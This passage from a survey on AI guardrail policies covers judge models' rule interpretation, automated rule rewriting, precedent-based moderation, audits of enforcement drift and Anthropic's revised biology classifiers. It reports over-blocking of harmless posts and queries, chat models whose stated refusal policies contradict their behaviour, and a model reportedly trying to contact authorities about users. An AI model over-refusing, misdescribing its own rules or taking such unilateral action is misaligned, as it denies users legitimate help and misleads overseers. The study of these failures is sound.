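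The researchers also tested how the judges read a rule without instructions on how to interpret it. They gave each judge a "Narrow" instruction, to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and separately a "Broad" one, to serve the rule's purpose even if that means departing from the literal text. For conversations where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict matched the one the judge gave without any instruction. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, but the lean varied by rule. Broad readings dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks, while most of the judges read a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly. A provider that gives no reading instructions therefore leaves the method of interpretation to the judge, and may not notice when that method changes.

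### Telling every judge how to read

Narrow and Broad were two of the 12 instructions that He and colleagues tested. The researchers adapted the other ten from canons in *Reading Law*, a 2012 guide by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. "Omitted Case", for example, tells the judge not to stretch a rule to matters it doesn't cover. "Surplus Meaning" tells it to assume that every word adds meaning, "Negative Implication" to treat a list as complete, and "Harmonization" to read the parts of a rule as compatible.

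The researchers took the five rules that divided the judges most and applied each to 5,000 conversations, once without instructions and once with each of the 12. All five judges received the same instruction at the same time. The table gives the average entropy.

| What the response must do | No instruction | Most helpful instruction | Least helpful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
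| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three tied) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad and Harmonization) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

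The best instruction for each rule reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, but the judges still disagreed often. Entropy among five judges can't exceed 0.97 bits on any one conversation, so even at the lowest average in the table, 0.40 bits, they split on at least 41% of conversations.

No instruction worked for every rule. Negative Implication helped most with two rules and least with another. Omitted Case reduced entropy from 0.59 to 0.41 for the rule about assumptions but didn't help with the rule about human control, where entropy rose slightly, within the margin of error.

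An instruction can also settle some disagreements and start others. To check for this, He and colleagues took the average fall in entropy on conversations where the judges had disagreed and subtracted the average rise on those where they had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, the result was positive only for Surplus Meaning, even though every instruction lowered that rule's average entropy in the table. The two measures differ because the judges had initially agreed on only about 14% of conversations, and the subtraction gives those as much weight as the other 86%. The plain average is probably the better guide for a rule this divisive, but a provider should worry more about new disagreements when judges usually apply a rule consistently.

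He and colleagues expect reading instructions to help by leaving judges fewer permissible readings. They attribute some of the failures to models not following instructions well. But an instruction can also be too vague to produce agreement even among judges who follow it perfectly. The Broad instruction tells a judge to ask what a reasonable designer would have wanted, and five models can easily answer that differently. With this instruction, entropy for the rule about human control was 0.66, no better than with no instruction.

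Picking a reading instruction is a value choice that affects every case under the rule. He et al. recommend choosing a different instruction for each rule, which makes sense if the only aim is consistency. But if staff pick whichever instruction has the lowest entropy, nobody has decided whether the provider wants that rule read narrowly or broadly.

### Rewriting a rule until interpreters agree

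Staff can clarify a rule by hand, as Anthropic's did with its biology rules. He and colleagues automated the job. They state the aim as an optimisation problem:

C* = arg min over C of [ max over s of D_C(s) + λΩ(C) ]

The best ruleset, C*, minimizes the disagreement on its most divisive conversation plus a weighted penalty, λΩ(C). Ω(C) penalizes unwanted changes, such as straying from the original wording, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

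The experiment simplified the formula. The researchers rewrote five rules one at a time and averaged entropy over a set of difficult conversations instead of searching for the worst one. They also replaced the panel of five models with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each conversation 12 times, once under each reading instruction. If one of the 12 judgments differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.41 bits. The researchers counted a conversation as difficult if its entropy was at least 0.9 bits, which requires at least four dissenting judgments.

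In one version, a smaller model received the rule and three difficult conversations, then wrote ten possible revisions of the rule. The software kept the revision with the lowest average entropy on a set of 100 difficult conversations. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the improvement fell below 0.01.

Seven people compared the old and new wordings of the five rules, and a majority thought the meaning had survived in only one. The rule "minimize long-term risks for humanity" had become a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", presumably because the refiner had fitted the rule to one of its sample conversations. The revision scored well because it's easy to agree on whether a response contains a song.

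The other version used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and learns to produce attempts that score higher. The reward for a revised rule was:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording

The similarity term was meant to keep revisions close to the original, but it's weak. When a model was trained on a single rule, every practice conversation had an entropy of at least 0.9 under the old wording, so keeping that wording earned at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. A completely different rule on which all the interpreters agreed would earn 0.80. Similarity also depends on how many characters change, so adding "not" to a rule can reverse its meaning while barely lowering the similarity score.

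The best results came from a refiner that trained on all five rules in turn. The researchers tested its revisions on 5,000 new conversations.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "must discourage and oppose" | "must not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family, property and similar rights | "must respect" | "must not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
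| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | "must respect" | "must not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "must minimize overall threats to humanity" | "must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "must minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "must prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

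These reductions are large. A provider would see an average of 0.033 if one of 12 interpreters dissented in about 8% of conversations and all 12 agreed in the rest.

The first three revisions turn a duty into a ban. It may be unclear whether a response about spreadsheets "respects" freedom of religion, but it clearly doesn't violate it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from settling what happens when a rule is irrelevant, which is useful and fairly harmless. But the change also affects cases where the rule is relevant. A neutral account of how the Atlantic slave trade was financed passes the new rule because it doesn't promote or condone slavery, but it may fail the old one, which required the response to oppose slavery. He and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning shifted here, although their discussion swaps the old and new wordings.

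The last two revisions are harder to explain because they still impose a duty. Interpreters might all agree that an ordinary response complies because it creates no risk, or all agree that it breaks the rule because it does nothing to reduce risk. Entropy would be close to zero either way, but a guardrail enforcing the rule would allow nearly everything in the first case and block nearly everything in the second.

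A majority of the seven annotators accepted each of these five revisions. They scored a revision 1 if it mostly kept the rule's meaning, 0 if they were unsure and −1 if it changed the meaning significantly. The average was 1.00 for both rules about humanity but only 0.43 for the rule about torture. Other refiners did worse. One that had trained only on the rule about long-term risks changed it to "must prioritize long-term consequences for humanity", which no longer specifies that the consequences should be good. That revision averaged −0.71.

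Another problem is that the researchers used a single model to choose which rules to rewrite. They picked the five on which Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts varied most across the 12 reading instructions. These include the rules about torture and freedom of thought, on which the five different models had mostly agreed. The rule about equality divided the models more than any other, but it was among the most stable when Qwen was the only judge, with an entropy of no more than 0.029. Qwen's reading of equality apparently stayed the same under almost any instruction, while other models had different readings. A provider that simulates its panel with a single model could therefore miss its most divisive rule. He and colleagues leave rewriting with several judge models to future work.

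### How other rules change a rule's meaning

Rewriting one rule at a time has a further limitation, because a guardrail usually has to apply many rules together. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, tested six models on a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec with 57 rules. The models judged 500 conversations against the whole list and then against each rule separately.

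All six models were more lenient when they saw the whole list of rules. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule about regulated advice, such as medical advice. When it saw all 57 rules, it found no major violations.

Liao and colleagues call a model inconsistent if its verdict on the whole list differs from the one its separate verdicts imply, since breaking any one rule should count as breaking the list. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules to 40–80% when it had all 57. Some of that increase occurs because more separate checks create more chances for error. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, and its errors were independent, then 1 − 0.99^57,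 or about 44%, of conversations would have at least one false report. But this can't explain the leniency, which also appeared when the researchers compared verdicts on individual rules.

Leniency is sometimes correct. A long answer may break the rule "Be concise and conversational" when a judge sees only that rule, but be acceptable once the judge also sees a rule that asks for thoroughness. Courts read statutes as a whole for the same reason. It's more worrying that all six models were also less likely to find a violation of a safety-critical rule, which forbids an AI from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

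In one attempt to fix the inconsistency, Liao and colleagues made the models give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, which helped three models and made two worse. Training worked better. When they rewarded Gemma-4-31B for making its overall verdict match its separate ones, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They point out that they could equally well have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall one. Either approach would make the model more consistent, but the first makes it stricter and the second more lenient, so someone has to decide how strict the policy is meant to be.

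The researchers also built RuleForge, a system that rewrites whole rulesets. One AI agent revises the rules to reduce disagreement while another looks for conversations that are still ambiguous. The system penalizes revisions using a set of criteria for whether they depart from the original intent, rather than a count of changed characters. The researchers ran it ten times and tested the two best rulesets on 500 new conversations. With these rulesets, 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% went from consistent to inconsistent.

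Both rulesets gained "meta-rules" that rank the other rules and create exemptions. These are sensible additions, but deciding which rule prevails is one of the most important choices in a policy, and Gemma-4-31B made that choice here. The same model also searched for the ambiguous conversations and judged the results, so it could easily have missed its own misreadings. Liao and colleagues say that people should check every ruleset the system generates and that developers should define these rankings explicitly.

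### Deciding by precedent

The remaining approach does not use the rule's wording to make the decision. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides each new post by a vote among similar past cases.

A model called NoteCap turns a post, including any images and video, into a short structured record containing the phrases most likely to matter, copied from the post, along with its main claim, topic and style of expression. Another model converts the record into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then finds the 16 most similar of 40,000 labelled cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and its label counts as a vote only if the new post meets that threshold. The system chooses the label with the most votes and breaks ties by the average similarity of the supporting cases. If none of the 16 is close enough,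 the post goes to a person.

Suppose nine of the 16 cases qualify, five labeled "safe" and four "low-risk". The post is labeled "safe" by five votes to four. If the platform later decides to be stricter about such posts, moderators search the library for cases that the change affects and relabel them, without retraining a model or editing a prompt. Once two of the five "safe" cases become "low-risk", the same post is labeled "low-risk" by six votes to three.

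To test this, the researchers collected 50,000 public posts about antagonism between men and women, a subject that Xiaohongshu moderates. Twenty Xiaohongshu moderators sorted the posts into four risk levels. To simulate a policy change, experts then wrote four exemptions, which covered constructive views, legal education, factual accounts of one individual, and non-hostile emotion such as regret over a lost relationship. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

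The table compares CaseLaw with other methods before and after the change. Precision is the percentage of posts given a label that deserved it, and recall is the percentage of posts deserving a label that received it. Both are averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
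| Trained classifier that also looks up cases (Class-RAG) | 79.5 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77.2 | 76.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Model that reads the policy, without examples | 49.8 | 49.8 | 45.9 | 46.1 |

CaseLaw lost less than two percentage points, while the two trained systems lost 11 to 14. Their larger drop is to be expected from classifiers that learned the old boundary, and retraining them on the new labels might well narrow the gap. The model that read the policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was fairly small, so its poor result doesn't show that the best policy models would also do worse than precedents.

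All the researchers work for the platform, which supplied the posts and the moderators. They also tested CaseLaw on public data. On one public set of prompts in five categories, its precision averaged 90.0%, compared with 84.8% for Class-RAG, but that test involved no change of policy.

The method saves computing work but not necessarily human work. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in the library needed relabeling, which would take 133 hours at a minute each. A policy model's author can make the same change by adding four exemptions to a prompt, although the model may misapply them. Precedents are probably better suited to a platform that already employs many moderators than to a small developer with a new policy and no cases.

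The number of posts the system refers to human reviewers also matters. Lu and colleagues define a measure for this but report no figure. They count a referred post as a miss when they calculate recall, so the share referred can't have exceeded about 16% on average across the four levels under the original policy. The true share may be lower, but on a platform with a million posts a day, even 5% would be 50,000 posts.

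CaseLaw avoids some of the instability of policy models. In five runs on the same posts, it retrieved the same five closest cases for each post every time. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote the structured records instead of NoteCap, the five closest cases changed between runs for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. However, consistency on identical posts doesn't guarantee that a paraphrased post will get the same result.

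Under this system, moderators make the value choices through thousands of individual labels. Whoever chooses the library's cases also influences the results. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the system's macro-F1 score fell from 83.8 to 69.3, because common labels won votes simply by having more cases. The individual choices are easy to inspect and correct, but nobody has to state the principle behind them. Each case includes a written reason that moderators can read when they audit the library, but the reasons don't affect the vote. CaseLaw matches cases only by similarity, so it can't set aside a precedent because the reason for it doesn't apply, as a judge can.

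Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, imagine a model that works more like a court, comparing a new post with an allowed example and a prohibited one and explaining which it resembles more. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly suggests combining general principles with examples. A model could then use the principle to decide which similarities matter, but it would again have to interpret the principle.

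### Agreement on the wrong reading

All of these methods can make verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose a policy's author would block 70 of 100 disputed conversations and allow the other 30. Under the existing rule, five judges split 3–2 on every conversation, so the entropy of their verdicts is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, but the majority always agrees with the author. If a rewriting system then finds a narrower rule under which all five judges allow all 100 conversations, entropy falls to zero, but the guardrail wrongly allows 70 of them.

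Human review catches absurd revisions like the song but is a weak check on subtle ones. He and colleagues had annotators compare two sentences, and a change in meaning may be hard to see until someone applies both to a difficult case. They could have learned more by first asking the policy's author to decide a sample of disputed conversations, then scoring each revision on how often it produced the same answers. CaseLaw's labels come closer to this, since moderators decided actual posts. But CaseLaw's researchers checked a tenth of the labels in each round and had moderators redo the work until agreement exceeded 95%, so the labels may also reflect some pressure to agree.

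Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that some rules have no single right answer, and they criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement as noise. Judges split on 85% of conversations about humanity's benefit, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues take as a sign that reasonable people hold different moral views and that the rule has left a moral choice to the model. They think unanimous agreement could have been worse, because the choice would still be there but nobody would see it.

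This is a good argument about rules such as "be unbiased", where people have different ideas of fairness, but the 85% is poor evidence for it. Many WildChat conversations have nothing to do with benefiting humanity, and if judges disagree about whether a spreadsheet formula shows a desire to do so, that isn't a moral disagreement. Researchers would need to let judges mark a rule as not applicable before treating disagreement as either noise or pluralism.

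He and colleagues accept that ambiguity sometimes reflects a legitimate trade-off, and do not claim that providers can or should remove all of it. They also acknowledge that their work barely addresses when people have good reason to want it. But they argue that AI systems lack the institutions that make vague laws tolerable. In a short summary of the research, *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus, which Anthropic reported might try to contact the authorities about a user's "egregiously immoral" behaviour. They suggest that a rule favouring responses "less risky for humanity in the long run" could explain this. They acknowledge in the full paper that the link is speculative, but the example shows why a developer might not want to leave such a rule open to interpretation. Kolt and colleagues also favour legal methods of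 interpretation, partly because these methods are comparatively transparent.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to settle on one meaning to be useful, and a guardrail can't both block and allow a message. But they want people to know that a choice exists and to be able to contest it. They point to a system, described by Dave Wilner in a 2025 talk, that has a model judge each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy.

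With some models, this would send back clear cases too, as the experiments by Weng and colleagues suggest. A provider could never refer every disputed case on a large service, but it doesn't need to, because the purpose is to find gaps in the policy, and one answer from the policy's author can settle many similar cases. Staff could review a few hundred disputed cases a week, group those that raise the same question, and record the answer in the policy or as a precedent. Users still need an immediate verdict in the meantime, so the provider has to choose a default before it has decided what the rule means.

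## Audits of the gap between published policy and enforcement

Drift is a gap that opens between a published policy's text and what the guardrail enforces, and it can occur even when the written rule is clear. Outside researchers look for drift by sending test cases to the system and comparing its verdicts with the published wording.

### Three routes to drift

Enforcement can drift from the published policy when staff edit the policy but the guardrail stays the same. A trained classifier needs retraining to apply the edit, and a policy model may ignore it, as Li and colleagues found. Reviewers may also miss the problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that judge images under changing policies, reports that even people easily misjudge an image when a small clause changes the correct answer.

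A guardrail can also change while the written policy stays the same. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) studied Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service that its developers often retrained. Rescoring all the language models in a well-known benchmark with a newer version of Perspective API changed the models' ranking. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so policies that rely on the model's scores may need recalibrating. A platform that blocks every post scored above 0.7 could therefore start enforcing a different rule without changing its policy or its threshold.

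Finally, events can change what a policy's words cover. Llama Guard 3, Meta's openly available guardrail, has a rule against incorrect information about when, where and how to vote. If a state moves an election, an answer that gives the old date starts to break the rule. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* states that this category may require up-to-date knowledge, as may defamation and intellectual property.

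A single audit can find a gap between policy and enforcement, but showing how it arose usually requires repeating the same test. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and every week they ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation service. They used the same version of each page every time, so a lasting change in the results had to come from the system.

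In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues point out that both coincided with political events, but the timing doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI intended them. Both changes were in the chat models' own refusals, not in a separate guardrail.

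### What two published rules imply for reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audits how AI systems treat reclaimed slurs, which members of a community use among themselves with pride or affection. It covers the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, a slur against gay men). Each can be an insult or a friendly greeting, depending on who is writing to whom.

Llama Guard 3's hate category covers responses that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", such as race, sex or sexual orientation. The categories follow those of MLCommons. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) defines demeaning people as ridiculing, insulting or condemning them for such characteristics, and dehumanizing them as suggesting they are subhuman or like animals. A woman who proudly calls herself the b-word does none of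 these things. The rule doesn't mention slurs, so a faithful reader would allow most reclaimed uses.

The hate-speech rule in Google's *Model Page* for its guardrail ShieldGemma is harder to interpret. It lists "racial slurs" as an example of content targeting identity, but allows references to a protected group "in a positive manner". If a Black user greets a friend with the n-word, the example seems to forbid it, but the exception seems to permit it. The case for allowing the f-word and the b-word is stronger because they aren't racial slurs.

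An audit can find drift from a written policy only where the policy clearly covers the case. A guardrail that blocks the greeting would depart from Llama Guard 3's published rule, but might be consistent with a defensible reading of ShieldGemma's.

### How the systems judged 300 posts

Chance and Chang used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026). At least five members of the community targeted by the slur labelled each post. They had to assume that the author also belonged to the community and say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang counted pride and camaraderie as "reclaimed" and "neither" as "derogatory", and used the majority's answer as the reference label. About 59% of the posts were labelled reclaimed.

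The audit covered four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, OpenAI's omni-moderation, and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, and WildLlama). It used Perspective API as a baseline because many platforms relied on it and its operators are now retiring it.

The systems agreed poorly with the community's labels. Across all the posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so some systems did worse than chance. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly all scored below zero and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation exceeded that accuracy, and only after Chance and Chang gave them extra instructions.

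Systems built for moderation did not consistently outperform general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it was built on, but WildGuard had the lowest accuracy of all, at 37%. It flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one, so it was presumably reacting to the slur alone. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always under the hate category, which shouldn't cover them on a faithful reading.

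### How far to trust the comparison

The annotators also disagreed with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is zero when people agree no more often than chance. Alpha for whether a slur was reclaimed at all was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. If six people agree no more often than chance, their majority vote contains almost no information about the post, so no model could be expected to match it, and another member of the community probably wouldn't either.

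This makes the n-word result hard to interpret. Chance and Chang suggest that the systems are worst at handling language reclaimed within Black communities, but low agreement among the annotators could produce the same kappa. The earlier paper provides better evidence of bias. Its annotators said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective API's score differed from the share who said yes by an average of 0.42 when annotators assumed the poster was Black, but by only 0.14 when they assumed the poster was an outsider. The API gave every such post a score of at least 0.40. It scored the posts as if outsiders had written them, which would lead it to suppress Black users' ordinary conversation.

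The annotators had information about the author that the systems lacked. When the instructions told them to assume nothing about the author, 58.5% of their answers called the slur derogatory. The basic prompt Chance and Chang gave the models didn't say who the author was, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong may have been reasonable guesses about a stranger's post.

Converting every output to "reclaimed" or "derogatory" caused further problems. Several annotators noticed that the f-slur sometimes meant cigarettes, as it does in British slang. The correct answer for such a post is "neither", which Chance and Chang counted as derogatory, so a guardrail that sensibly allowed the post would be marked wrong. They also counted every "unsafe" verdict as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although a post can use a slur affectionately and be unsafe for another reason. This matters little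 for Llama Guard 3, which almost always gave hate as the category, but more for WildGuard, which reports no category and was built to judge requests to a chatbot, not posts.

The results for omni-moderation need particular caution because the labels and written reasons that Chance and Chang report probably came from a chat model running alongside the service. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a service that returns flags, categories and scores, and their paper mentions an "integrated configuration". The scores are better evidence about the guardrail itself. They were often high for reclaimed uses and close to zero for many derogatory uses, especially of the b-word.

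All these systems are old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 came out in 2024, and omni-moderation is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. Newer models may make better use of context, but the audit is still relevant because omni-moderation is still the model in OpenAI's current developer guide.

### What happened when the policy defined reclaimed use

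A provider whose guardrail blocks reclaimed slurs could state in the policy that they are allowed. Chance and Chang tested this with ShieldGemma by adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation and comparing the probabilities the model gave before and after.

On average, the probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word it fell almost equally, by 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which looks like a large improvement. But because most of the posts were reclaimed, labelling all of them that way would have scored higher still:

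F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, not better at telling the two uses apart. This matches what Gupta and Tanwisuth found for clearer prompts. A provider that added this exemption would block fewer harmless posts but also miss more real abuse.

A longer prompt for the general-purpose models defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It brought the labels from GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' labels, but most of the labels it changed for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. The prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, so the definitions may not account for all of the gains.

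Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. They base this on the words in the models' written explanations. With the longer prompt, words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", became prominent. "Reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Comments on particular posts, such as calling the b-word "playful", largely disappeared.

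These word counts are weak evidence that the models ignored the definitions. A model that applies a definition properly will mention its terms even when explaining why a post doesn't meet it. The uneven changes in the labels are better evidence, and they show that a definition can help one model and harm another.

Chance and Chang describe Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as impossible to steer by amending the policy, but they ran each system under only one condition, so they didn't test this.

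### Asking chat models to state their own rules

An auditor who can't see a model's rules might ask the model to state them. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) did this with four chat models, then checked whether their behavior matched the rules they stated. The study tested the models' own refusals, not separate guardrails.

Mittal asked each model about 45 categories of harm, including when it would refuse, when it would comply and whether the framing of a request mattered. The answers were then sorted into four types. An absolute rule allows no exceptions. A conditional rule makes exceptions, for instance for educational purposes. An adaptive rule also depends on framing, such as whether the request is for fiction. An opaque answer is too vague to test. Mittal then gave the models harmful requests in new conversations, without any reminder of their stated rules.

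The table shows how often each model's behaviour contradicted its stated rule, averaged over categories, with the number of categories in brackets.

| Model | Absolute rules | Conditional rules | Adaptive rules | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68% (9) | 68% (4) | 36% (32) | (0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74% (34) | 88% (4) | 46% (7) | (0) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% (36) | 82% (5) | 39% (4) | (0) |
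| o4-mini | 22% (20) | 22% (9) | 0% (3) | (13) |

In about 82% of all the contradictions, a model complied with a request in a category where its stated policy was to refuse every request. The stated policies of all four models had the same type of rule for only five of the 45 categories.

The lower rates for adaptive rules probably result from how Mittal scored them. Each category had 10 original requests and about 200 rewordings, including dialect, misspellings and translations. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the originals almost equally often, at 67% and 66%. The models refused the rewordings much less often, with GPT-4.1 refusing only 23%. The paper's figures imply about 113 contradictions across GPT-4.1's 32 adaptive categories. At a 36% contradiction rate, scoring only the 10 originals in each category would produce 116 contradictions, while scoring all 210 requests would produce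 about 2,400. Mittal therefore seems to have scored adaptive rules on the originals alone, and the other rules mostly on rewordings.

Some contradictions also arise when a model behaves acceptably but describes its own policy wrongly. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated policy was to always refuse requests involving "religious proselytizing", but it then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Writing the post was harmless, so the error was in the stated policy. Being asked about its safety policy had apparently led the model to classify the topic as forbidden.

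o4-mini was the most consistent model, but it wouldn't describe its policy for 13 categories. A separate filter on Microsoft's Azure platform also blocked some of its requests before it could answer, and Mittal counted these as refusals. Some of the apparent consistency may therefore belong to the filter.

A chat model's description of its own rules is a poor substitute for the rules themselves. It would be even less useful for auditing a separate guardrail, because the model may have no information about the rules the guardrail actually applies.

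### What an outside auditor can't see

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) notes that established platforms generally keep their detailed policies, algorithms and enforcement data private. An auditor therefore has to compare verdicts with whatever text the company publishes, and a mismatch has several possible explanations.

Suppose a platform's published policy bans hate speech, and its guardrail blocks a Black user's friendly use of the n-word. The guardrail may have mistakenly reacted to the word without considering the context. The provider may have set a low threshold and accepted such blocks as part of its safety margin. Or an unpublished rule may ban the word outright because staff cannot check who the author is. A provider can also change a definition over time, as Anthropic has done with its definition of risky vulnerability finding. The user sees the same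 block in every case, though the remedy might be to retrain the guardrail, raise the threshold or argue about the rule.

Access to scores helps auditors a little. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score and a flag for each category, but not the threshold above which it flags a message. In the OpenAI forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer complains that users have to guess it. An auditor can narrow it down by sending many messages. If a message scored at 0.41 passes and one scored at 0.43 is flagged, the threshold probably lies between those scores. Auditors still can't tell why OpenAI chose that threshold, and they learn even less from a guardrail that returns only a block.

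Openly available guardrails allow a better test. An auditor can run ShieldGemma on posts that reclaim slurs and posts that use them as insults, then compare the scores. If the scores are similar, no threshold will separate the two groups. However, a platform that uses ShieldGemma can write its own policy and choose its own threshold, so an audit of the public version may not describe what the platform enforces.

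Auditors also rarely see real traffic. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes an audit in which bots sent messages through AutoMod, the automated moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch. Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful content. This is strong evidence that AutoMod misses a lot of hateful content, but it doesn't show how much Twitch's users see.

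The mix of cases matters even more when an auditor wants to know what share of blocks are correct. Suppose a guardrail blocks 90% of violations and 2% of harmless posts. In a test set where half the posts are violations, about 98% of its blocks are correct. If only 1% of real posts are violations, then out of 10,000 posts it correctly blocks 90 and wrongly blocks 198, so only 31% of its blocks are correct.

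Some audits use real posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) collected tweets and checked five months later whether each was still online. This method measures the outcome on a live platform, but it doesn't show whether a missing tweet was removed by a guardrail, a moderator or its own author.

Companies could make outside checks easier by publishing the right records. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, proposes comparing a platform's records with its stated accuracy target. For example, a platform might claim that at least 95% of its one million removals were correct, which allows for up to 50,000 mistakes. If it later reversed 60,000 removals as mistakes, the claim would be false. Reversing only 10,000 wouldn't prove the claim true, because most of the people it wronged might never have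 complained.

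## How providers revise a guardrail's rules after release

Outside auditors can rarely tell why a guardrail blocked a harmless request, but the provider knows and sometimes explains. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic published several accounts of how it was changing the guardrails on its model Claude Fable 5. It relaxed its rules on biology, tightened and then relaxed its rules on cybersecurity, and told users when it was restricting their AI research.

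### How Anthropic narrowed its biology rules

On earlier models, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked a much wider set. It said it did this because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Anthropic's most capable models, without being trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers need this skill to design viruses that deliver gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

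Anthropic couldn't yet separate the two uses precisely, so it launched Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost all biology queries and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The broad block let people use Fable 5 sooner for other topics, but questions about something like a blood test usually went to the weaker model.

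Over several weeks that summer, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail the harmless uses it should allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm). On 7 August, 59 days after launch, Anthropic announced that in its tests the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks (switches to a weaker model) across its products by about 85%.

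After the update, Fable 5 could answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biologists.

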